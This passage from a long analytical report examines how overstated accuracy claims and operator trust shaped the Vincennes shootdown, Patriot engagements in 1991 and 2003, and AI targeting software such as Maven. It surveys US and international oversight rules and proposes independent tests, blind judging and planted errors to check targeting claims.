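| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its air corridor | Veering into an attack position |

The transponder is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft answers a coded radio query. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so a Mode III signal does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

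The Mode II reading was probably real but came from a different aircraft. When the airliner took off, the ship's identification supervisor selected it on his console and sent a query. His equipment did not follow the airliner and kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, until he moved the setting by hand. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered. The supervisor announced that the contact was an F-14. The ship's main computer never linked a Mode II signal to the flight, and a colleague who queried the airliner again got only Mode III.

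The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. In the last minute another operator, the tactical information coordinator, kept calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress disregard information that conflicts with what they expect. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have called out the decreasing distance to the aircraft, and that listeners mistook it for the altitude. The tapes do show the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered, but 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

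The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. He told the inquiry he had "no reason to doubt" the people he worked with.

### Whether the crew rejected the machine

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's report does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. An operator first labeled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". After the Mode II report, another operator tagged it as an F-14 on the ship's large screens.

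Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed, course and transponder signal correctly. The captain's adviser never looked at the height, so it is too strong to say that the crew rejected these measurements. He acted more out of trust in his colleagues than distrust of the computer. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from early leaks that the inquiry blamed the operators. That is closer to the evidence, but it leaves out the equipment that kept querying the wrong place.

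A rule to check what the sensors had measured before acting on a label somebody had typed in would have helped the Vincennes crew more than a general rule to trust or distrust the machine. The crew needed to believe the correct height on their consoles but doubt the F-14 label on the large screens. That label was their own mistake, displayed in the same place as the radar's measurements, much as Maven displayed an old human error about the Minab school. Checking was hard because the large screens could not show an aircraft's height. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it and look for a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft.

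The reviewing officers disagreed about whether correct altitude reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty believed that a captain who relied only on the computer's data might not have fired. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still attack. The order of events gives Crist's view some support. Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, when he already believed he was facing an F-14, but he waited. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, though by then he was also running out of time.

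Crowe's first statements to the press had repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists them: the aircraft was flying at over 500 mph, diving, and outside its corridor. The Pentagon's inquiry contradicted all three within seven weeks. It could do so only because the ship had recorded its data.

### The Patriot's score in 1991

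The Army had no comparable tapes for the Patriot because it did not routinely run data recorders on its batteries, apparently for fear that they would cause malfunctions. It had developed the missile to shoot down aircraft and then adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. In early 1991, Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. These were Soviet-designed missiles that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to fly further.

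Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), who began their work as a panel of the American Physical Society, traced how the claims shrank in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They estimated that Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds, where "engaged" means only that a crew launched at least one missile at the target. Exact numbers are classified, so the counts in the last column are approximate.

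| Date | Claim or finding | Share | Out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Army: successful engagements | 96% | 42 |
| May 1991 | Army: successful engagements | 69% | 30 |
| April 1992 | Army: successful engagements | 59% | 26 |
| September 1992 | GAO: strong evidence of a destroyed warhead | 9% | 4 |
| September 1992 | GAO: weaker evidence of a destroyed warhead | 16% | 7 |

GAO found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in 9% of Patriot engagements. The summary of the GAO report refers to launches in one sentence and engagements in others, but the figure most likely means a share of all engagements. It is often mistaken for the Patriot's success rate, but Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof. GAO concluded that the data could not show how well the Patriot had performed.

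Earlier that year, GAO had examined an Army assessment that put the rate at about 70%. One of its two main sources was a spreadsheet an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed. In several entries, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other source was a draft report by an engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. One photograph described as showing a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

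### Why a miss can look like a hit

The Patriot used in 1991 did not have to touch its target, because a fuse set off the warhead near the Scud, scattering roughly 900 pellets of 50 grams each. If the fuse detected no target in the expected time, the missile self-destructed as a safety measure. From the ground, a hit and a miss could both look like a flash in the sky near a Scud.

Hits were even harder to judge because the Scuds broke up as they fell through the atmosphere. A missile that comes apart beside an exploding Patriot looks destroyed, but its warhead may still be falling. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, so an unexploded warhead was weak evidence of a hit. Radar tracks could show that a Patriot had come close, but not what it did to the warhead.

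The Army also counted a success if a Patriot had knocked the warhead off course and out of the defended area. Sullivan and colleagues doubted that the pellets could do this by impact alone, and a rough sum supports them. A 50-gram pellet that hits a 300-kilogram warhead at 3,500 metres a second changes its speed by about

0.05 × 3,500 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.6 metres a second

so a warhead with ten seconds left to fall would land about six metres from where it was heading. The blast, or damage to the warhead's shape, could move it further. But these Scuds were erratic anyway, and it would be hard to say where one would have landed without the Patriot.

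Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92. He pointed out that Scuds had done more damage in Israel after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it did not fit a success rate of 96%. He and his colleague George Lewis then analysed television footage of the engagements. According to GAO (1992), Postol relied heavily on 140 videos and concluded that the Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads. Experts from universities, industry and government told GAO that the videos were unreliable, partly because of poor image quality and lack of depth.

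The objection about depth is fairly weak, because a flat picture can make two objects look closer together than they are but never further apart. Any error should therefore make the Patriot look more accurate than it was. The objection about timing is stronger, because a Scud travelling at two kilometres a second moves about 70 metres between video frames. A small gap on the screen therefore proves little, but a gap of several hundred metres is good evidence of a miss. Sullivan and colleagues examined all the technical challenges to the video analysis and found them largely unconvincing, but did not estimate the success rate themselves. They also report that Israel's wartime defence minister and its chief of staff later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

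The true rate was probably far below 59%, but nobody can give a reliable number. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the Patriot battery there had been running for over 100 hours, and that a software error that grew with running time had made it look for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, Army officials had received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy.

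### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Army again announced a perfect record of interceptions. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, called this "a wild twisting of the facts" in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), because an Army report listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine interceptions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, largely supported the Army's claim for the nine missiles that threatened areas Patriots were defending. Crews had engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

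Neither count includes the friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts 11 engagements, two of which hit coalition aircraft. So the Patriot may have stopped every missile it was supposed to stop, but it correctly classified only nine of its 11 targets, or 82%. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, led the Army's study of the human causes.

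Rare errors could make up such a large share of the engagements because coalition sorties far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile the Patriots engaged. The Patriots shot down an aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its crew fired in self-defence. Both men on board died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry, which found a chain of contributory factors:

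- The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, when they should have reflected the weapons Iraq had.
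- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed the rules, which the board counted among the causes.

Commanders responded by adding a human check, which contributed to the second accident. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode after the Tornado was lost, so the system would still fire unless an operator stopped it, but they kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Early in April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode,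 it launched an interceptor. The interceptor, a newer type with its own radar seeker, found no ballistic missile, locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The officer had the authority to prevent the launch and intended to use it, but either did not know or had forgotten what the switch would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and he was probably right, because the board already knew when it judged the officer that the track was false.

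The Defense Science Board blamed the Patriot shootdowns on poor IFF equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit conditions in Iraq. The IFF faults had already appeared in many exercises. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that operators had trusted the system naively, but he doubts that having a person monitor it is enough. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

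### From the reputation of 1991 to the trust of 2003

Of the three main sources, only Hawley connects the inflated scores of 1991 to the deaths of 2003, and he does so indirectly. He writes that the Army left the Gulf War "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. The Army also reduced the experience and training of its crews after that war. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He says a member of the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

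Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's includes that link. The board attributed the automatic operation to the need to cope with heavy missile attacks, which would have existed even if the Army had reported its 1991 results honestly. Hawley is a well-placed witness, but the Army had ignored his advice, and he declines to discuss how many Scuds the Patriots hit. His argument concerns the Army's pride in the system more than a particular false percentage. The link is plausible, but it depends on one insider's judgement, and none of the three sources shows that the crews of 2003 had the 1991 figures in mind.

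The 96% score measured how often the Patriot stopped a Scud, so even if it had been accurate, it would have been poor grounds for trusting the system near friendly aircraft. The relevant evidence was the close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, which Hawley says people reported anecdotally. A commander who had heard about the close calls but not the score would have been better prepared for 2003.

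### Learning from accidents

Inquiries can find causes that no experimenter would have thought to include, such as an IFF query left pointing at an airfield, or a "ready" order that the system treated as permission to fire. They also examine the whole organisation, so they can find problems such as a battery's radios still being in transit. The laboratory experiments could not have shown this because they measured how often individuals followed or ignored advice.

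These are only three shootdowns, and investigators studied them because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often crews trust a system too much. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the month before the Vincennes fired, but Fogarty counted them without examining how crews had decided to hold their fire. He also recorded that the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner, and that its captain judged the plane to be no threat. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading towards it.

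Investigators also struggle to determine which cause mattered most. The British board believed that a working IFF would have prevented the Tornado's loss, and that waiting to fire would probably have prevented it too. Investigators can't vary one factor at a time, as they could in an experiment, because they have only a single chain of events, and they already know how it ended.

The investigators' independence also matters, because Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. He recommended that nobody face discipline. Crist sent the captain's air adviser a private letter of censure, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The tapes limited how much this could affect the factual findings, but investigators could not recover from them what the captain and his adviser had called up on their own displays.

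Fogarty proposed combining the two kinds of evidence by having the Navy fly drones that imitate airliners close to simulated attackers in its live missile exercises. Crews would face realistic pressure, and the Navy could count the times they correctly held their fire.

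## Rules and offices that check targeting claims

An official check on a targeting claim is weaker when the command that made the claim controls the findings. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who investigated the Vincennes shootdown, worked for the command responsible for the ship, and Central Command has not shared the report on the Minab strike. The check also has to cover software that only advises people, and someone has to measure how often the software is right once troops are using it. No American rule or office in force, and no international text, meets all these requirements.

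| Rule or office | Covers advisory software? | Requires measured accuracy in use? | Can act against the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons | No | No, only tests before use and after changes | Senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Only in programmes it oversees | No, it mostly tests before full production | It reports to Congress but can't stop strikes |
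| US civilian harm staff | Yes, whatever chose the target | No, they study harm, not software | They only advise |
| Article 36 weapons reviews | Disputed | No | Each state reviews itself |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | Testing throughout a system's life, with no figure | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | Nothing agreed yet | Nothing agreed yet |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions. If a weapon can select and attack targets by itself,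 senior officials must usually approve it before development starts and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which weapons have waivers, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

These requirements are fairly demanding, but they don't apply to a program that recommends targets to a headquarters. The directive mentions functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, but only as part of a weapon system. The missile that hit the Minab school flew to coordinates that people had approved. Maven, which had recommended the site, is not a weapon, so nobody had to show a panel how often its recommendations were right.

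In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the defence analyst Bryan Clark says planners used to ask software only how to hit a given target, but now ask it what to attack and with which weapons. Clark thinks the old process had built-in checks because planners with different expertise took part, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision. His concern applies more to language models than to Minab, where the error was in a database entry that any planner could have checked against a recent photograph.

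Some Pentagon rules have applied to advisory software. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, including that systems should be reliable and that developers should test them throughout their working lives. But no panel has to approve a system against these principles before a command uses it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely", Lawfare reported. An accurate targeting program would presumably meet that description, but the description doesn't assign anyone to check whether a program is accurate.

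### The operational test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest thing in the Pentagon to an independent check on accuracy claims. Congress created it in 1983 because members didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons the services wanted to buy. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, and a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on how it performs in realistic conditions.

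In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant work and tasks the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Hegseth's complaint about redundancy has some merit, since the Army, Navy and Air Force run their own test agencies. But these agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and Congress created the central office to check them. Congress has protected a small part of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the defence secretary may not eliminate certain red teams (groups that attack a system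 to find its weaknesses) if they support operational testing.

The cuts came as testing was getting harder. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for diplomats, explains that engineers struggle to prove mathematically how an AI system will behave, so they depend on simulations and trials that give only a partial picture. To keep a figure current, testers must also repeat the work whenever the model or the battlefield changes, which takes staff.

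Even a fully staffed office might have passed Maven before Minab if its testers had tested it with accurate target records. They would have learned more by watching a headquarters use the software with real records. They might then have noticed that some staff expected Maven to warn them about old data, an expectation that accuracy scores don't measure.

### Maven's permanent status

In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "programme of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Brian Hudson's opinion article *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says the purpose was to secure Maven's funding and extend its use across the armed forces. It also says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran. The military was still investigating Minab when the Pentagon made the decision.

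The Pentagon is expanding AI quickly mainly because it expects to lose an advantage if it waits. Its policy is to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and Hegseth has set up a Barrier Removal Board to target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities", as Lawfare reports. There is a real case for speed. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia were useless until a contractor worked on them with the operators, so a rule that kept every imperfect tool away from troops would have prevented some improvements. But those operators could see the failures on video and disconnect the software. A planner who receives a ranked list of 1,000 sites usually cannot see which entries are wrong.

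Permanent status could help oversight a little. Congress can follow a programme with its own budget line more easily than an experiment, and the test office could decide to oversee it. But permanent status does not require anyone to publish an error rate. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing AI models, but Lawfare warns that under the January policy the framework may put less weight on safety than the law's wording suggests.

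### The civilian harm staff

Lloyd Austin, the previous defense secretary, adopted an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and the reporting on Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon set up a center to collect lessons and assigned staff in the regional commands to study civilian life around targets. The plan also called for people whose job was to challenge the assumptions behind a strike. Human Rights Watch has criticized American bombing, but its statement on the Minab school, *Iran* (2026), credited US forces with improved targeting and counted these advisory teams among the improvements.

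News organisations have reported that the Trump administration removed about 90% of the staff doing this work, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Hegseth says his priority is lethality. In September 2025 he told generals and admirals that he would end "overbearing" rules of engagement, which he argues restrict troops too much. A defender of the cuts could also argue that commanders already have lawyers and intelligence officers with a legal duty to protect civilians, so separate teams duplicate their work.

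This defence is weak for Central Command in 2026. Its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 41 days to 9 April, or about 317 a day. One adviser reviewing every target in 12-hour days would have had just over two minutes for each. Ten advisers splitting the work would have had about 23 minutes per target, enough to compare a fixed site with a recent image. In practice a team would concentrate on the riskiest targets, such as a school beside a naval base, provided someone had noticed the school.

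A command with fewer people looking for civilian harm will find less of the harm it causes. The harm assessments in Iraq and Syria were already missing many deaths, so the official record could show less harm after the cuts because fewer people are checking.

### Why approving a strike does not test the system

Commanders usually answer concerns about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as Admiral Brad Cooper did during the Iran war. Human review matters for legal responsibility and sometimes stops a bad strike, but it can't confirm a supplier's claim that 95% of recommended targets are correct. Testing that claim requires knowing what many targets actually were. Reviewers give their opinion before the strike and never learn the truth about most targets.

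Invented numbers show how approval can make a false claim look true. A supplier says that its system is right 95% of the time, but the real figure is 80%. The system recommends 1,000 targets, and reviewers approve all 800 correct ones. They catch 50 of the 200 wrong ones and approve the other 150. Their approval rate is

(800 + 150) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

which matches the supplier's claim exactly, although nearly 16% of the approved targets are wrong (150 ÷ 950). If the reviewers get tired and catch only 20 mistakes, the approval rate rises to 98%. An army that used approval as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the system had improved, when the only change was that people were checking it less.

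The reviewer may also be looking at the same faulty information as the system. Human Rights Watch argues that users often cannot see when a system is unreliable, so they may apply the law to a wrong picture of the battlefield. Hudson makes a similar point about officers who see a recommendation without the data behind it and have only seconds to decide. More time would help them catch visible errors, but not a wrong label in the underlying record, as at Minab.

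Human Rights Watch contends that an attacker who chooses a fast, AI-driven method cannot use lack of time as a legal excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right for fixed sites but is harder to apply to a mobile launcher, where the enemy controls the timing.

### Demands from Congress

Human Rights Watch called in March 2026 for a congressional hearing on how the military tells civilians from fighters, including AI's role. On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the Pentagon a week to disclose its findings on the Minab strike and asked for a specific plan to prevent another like it. A Pentagon official replied, "The investigation is ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The senators noted that, if Iran's death toll of more than 175 is right, the strike killed more civilians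 by mistake than any American strike since 1991, when bombs hit a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400.

The senators who signed were in the minority party, so they could ask questions but couldn't compel answers on their own. The hearing that did take place, on 16 September, had little more leverage because it was held before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass bills. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included decision-support systems in the hearing's scope. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, with nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. They warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio,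 2026). Two days later, Bloomberg published its account of the Minab review, including the staff's reliance on Maven, which none of the listed witnesses could have officially disclosed to Congress.

The more promising work has been on the annual defence bill, for which the House and Senate drafted different rules. A House subcommittee's text, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to extend its policy to software meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The text specifically covers target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. The new policy would have to require testing in proportion to the risk, records that auditors can trace, and periodic reviews of systems already in use.

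This would close the biggest gap in Directive 3000.09, and Clark called it a "big change". But it would leave the details to the defense secretary, who could decide how accurate a system must be and who measures it. Congress would receive a report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, but the reports would not have to include error rates. The Pentagon would not have to stop any current operation while it wrote the policy.

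The same House text would set a goal of getting new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy each system, and report their progress every year. Congress would then have regular figures on speed but not on accuracy. An official judged on the speed figures would have a reason to rush the tests.

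The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, has better rules on evidence. It would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, so investigators could reconstruct why a site was on a list. It would also make the operational test office responsible for establishing that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two thirds, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

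The Senate text includes a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House has proposed a reporting programme for AI incidents. Either could help the military spot repeated faults. It is less clear that they would have covered the Minab incident, because Maven worked roughly as its designers intended and the failure lay partly in what users expected of it. If the rules cover only malfunctions, a similar incident could go unrecorded.

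By mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate's had cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. Neither committee's framework would suspend a system automatically after a grave mistake. Hudson proposes automatically pausing the software in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until independent reviewers have examined it. Troops could lose a useful tool because of an error it didn't cause, and might replace it with something worse, but limiting the pause to similar missions reduces that risk. For Minab, such a pause might have meant rechecking old fixed targets for a few days while the software kept tracking launchers.

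### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

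Lawyers disagree about whether software that suggests targets is a "means or method of warfare". Some say it isn't, because it does no damage by itself. But an army that relies on it for thousands of targets has changed how it fights, which is surely what "method" refers to. States that exclude such software from the definition may never review whether it is lawful.

A legal review would not settle an accuracy claim. The state reviews itself, has no duty to publish the result, and bases its legal judgment on technical evidence from someone else. Human Rights Watch warns that these reviews rest on inadequate information when armies adopt AI faster than they can test it. A lawyer who accepts a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy and applies the law correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion if the true accuracy is 70%.

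### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI generally, including advisory software. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also says states should test each system rigorously for its defined uses throughout its working life.

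The declaration is unusual in naming automation bias, but its main remedy is training, which did nothing to reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiments. Its commitment to testing would help more, but it isn't binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep it. Human Rights Watch complains that texts like this use the word "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have under the law of war.

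The UN talks in Geneva could produce binding rules, but only for autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and others blocked formal negotiations. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

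Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Even a strong treaty would probably not cover Maven and Lavender, because a person approves the attack. An army could reduce that person's review to seconds and still fall outside the treaty, as long as it kept the formal approval.

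States discussed military AI more broadly at separate, informal UN exchanges in June 2026, and that wider scope is a better fit for decision-support software. Human Rights Watch used the exchanges to call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. It also asked states to develop common good practice on testing and on reviews after attacks. The exchanges created no duty to measure anything.

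After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. If it holds, it could reduce the risk of a machine starting an attack by itself. But both governments could comply by having an officer approve every recommendation on a list, so compliance would not show whether the list was accurate.

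### Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain's written rules go further than those of the United States. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI applies across its AI projects, including advisory software, and requires teams to assess risks, test systems and make named senior people responsible. The ministry still supervises itself, and the directive does not oblige it to publish error rates from operations. British forces are also pursuing faster strikes. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British troops tried out in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours or days to minutes, and so help double the army's lethality.

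NATO adopted principles for responsible AI in 2021 that include testing systems within well-defined uses and making their results traceable. Member states keep control of their own forces, so the alliance can't enforce these principles on a national air force. NATO also bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, and announced that the purchase had taken only six months.

Israel has published no comparable rule for decision-support systems. Its military cites internal orders on human review, and these would cover Lavender and Gospel, while Directive 3000.09 would not. But the army can change its requirements without telling the public, as it reportedly did when it relaxed the rule for confirming Lavender's predictions.

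## Checks that would expose an overstated claim

No rule now in force requires a military command to measure how often its recommended targets are what the software says they are. The methods for measuring this are mostly old. Auditors draw random samples, and airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test whether screeners notice them. Armed forces have seldom used such methods on targeting, so the case for each one rests mainly on the past claims it would have exposed and on some fairly simple arithmetic.

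### What a claim should state

A precision claim should include the task, the conditions and the denominator, meaning the total that the percentage is a share of. "Maven is 60% accurate" includes none of them. A usable claim, with invented numbers, would be "Version 12 marked vehicles as tanks in 3,000 drone pictures of snowy farmland, and checks on the ground found that 58% of those vehicles were tanks." An officer can see that this figure doesn't apply to buildings or to the tanks the software missed.

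This rule would have exposed the Tomahawk's 98% figure from 1991, which measured the missile's change from booster to cruising flight. It would also have exposed Lavender's 90%, because the army would have had to write "affiliated with Hamas" beside it. Conditions matter just as much. Air Force Times compares the Pentagon's figures for Maven in bad weather, which are below 30%, with the experience of Ukrainian drone companies. One interviewee, Matviyuk, said automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged.

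Stating a claim with its qualifiers takes almost no effort, but people drop them when they repeat the figure, as when a comparison of staff numbers became a gain in the time needed to "accurately target". Showing the conditions beside every score on the analyst's screen would help. A fully labelled figure can still be false, so it also matters who produced it.

### Testers who answer to nobody involved

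The testers should not work for the developer or for the command that wants the software. They should decide in advance what counts as correct, set the confidence threshold, and run the finished version on material the developer has never seen. The F-117 wing relaxed its definition of a hit during a war. Outside testers with a written definition would have had no reason to relax it, and the published hit rate would have been lower from the start.

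A small test is enough to refute a badly inflated claim. Suppose a supplier says that 95% of its system's recommendations are correct, but the true figure is 80%. Testers check 50 recommendations chosen at random. They would find six or more errors about 95% of the time, but only about 4% of the time if the supplier's figure were right.

Establishing ground truth takes the most work, because somebody has to know what was in each picture. Testers can photograph their own army's vehicles from every angle, but not an enemy's. A test score is therefore better treated as an upper limit on accuracy in the field than as a forecast of it. Testers also have to repeat the work for each new version of the system, and the Pentagon's central test office has half the staff it had in early 2025.

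Independent testers can still test the wrong thing, so they need real target records with the errors left in and time to watch a headquarters use the software.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In this design, an analyst looks at a picture of a site and writes down what the site is before seeing the software's label and the target file. The analyst may then change the answer, and the system keeps both versions. Kahn and colleagues used this order with their cadets, who seldom followed wrong advice, though the order may not be the reason.

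Asking someone to describe a site without telling them its suspected use could expose an overstated claim. Someone who had never heard the words "ISIS command centre" would probably have described the Razzo family's property in Mosul as two houses. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays CNN's findings, describes a satellite image of the Minab site from December 2025, less than three months before the strike. Many people were apparently playing in the yard. Few analysts asked to describe that image without context would have called the site a naval facility.

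The check requires a recent picture and an analyst who can't guess the expected answer. Anyone who knows that a picture came from a target list will start out suspicious, so the set of pictures should include ordinary buildings that nobody has nominated. The method suits buildings and vehicles much better than people. With a system like Lavender, which scores people, there is no picture to check. A second analyst would instead have to build a case from the intelligence without knowing the score, which could take hours for each name.

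The serious objection is that people who have committed themselves to an answer may cling to it when the machine is right, as some of the cadets seem to have done. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 900 are correct. An analyst judging blind disagrees with 15% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones:

900 × 0.15 = 135 correct targets disputed

100 × 0.80 = 80 wrong targets disputed

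Each of the 215 disputed targets can go to a third person with newer pictures and half an hour to review it. That comes to about 108 hours of work, or one shift for 14 people, and most of the 135 valid targets would go back on the list a day late. If the army instead dropped every disputed target, it would lose those 135 to avoid 80 wrong strikes. Many commanders would accept that trade for houses, but fewer would accept it for missile launchers about to fire.

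### Planted errors

In an exercise, trainers can mix targets they know to be wrong, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, with valid ones and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers approve. This gives the reviewers' catch rate, which can't be calculated from their overall approval rate.

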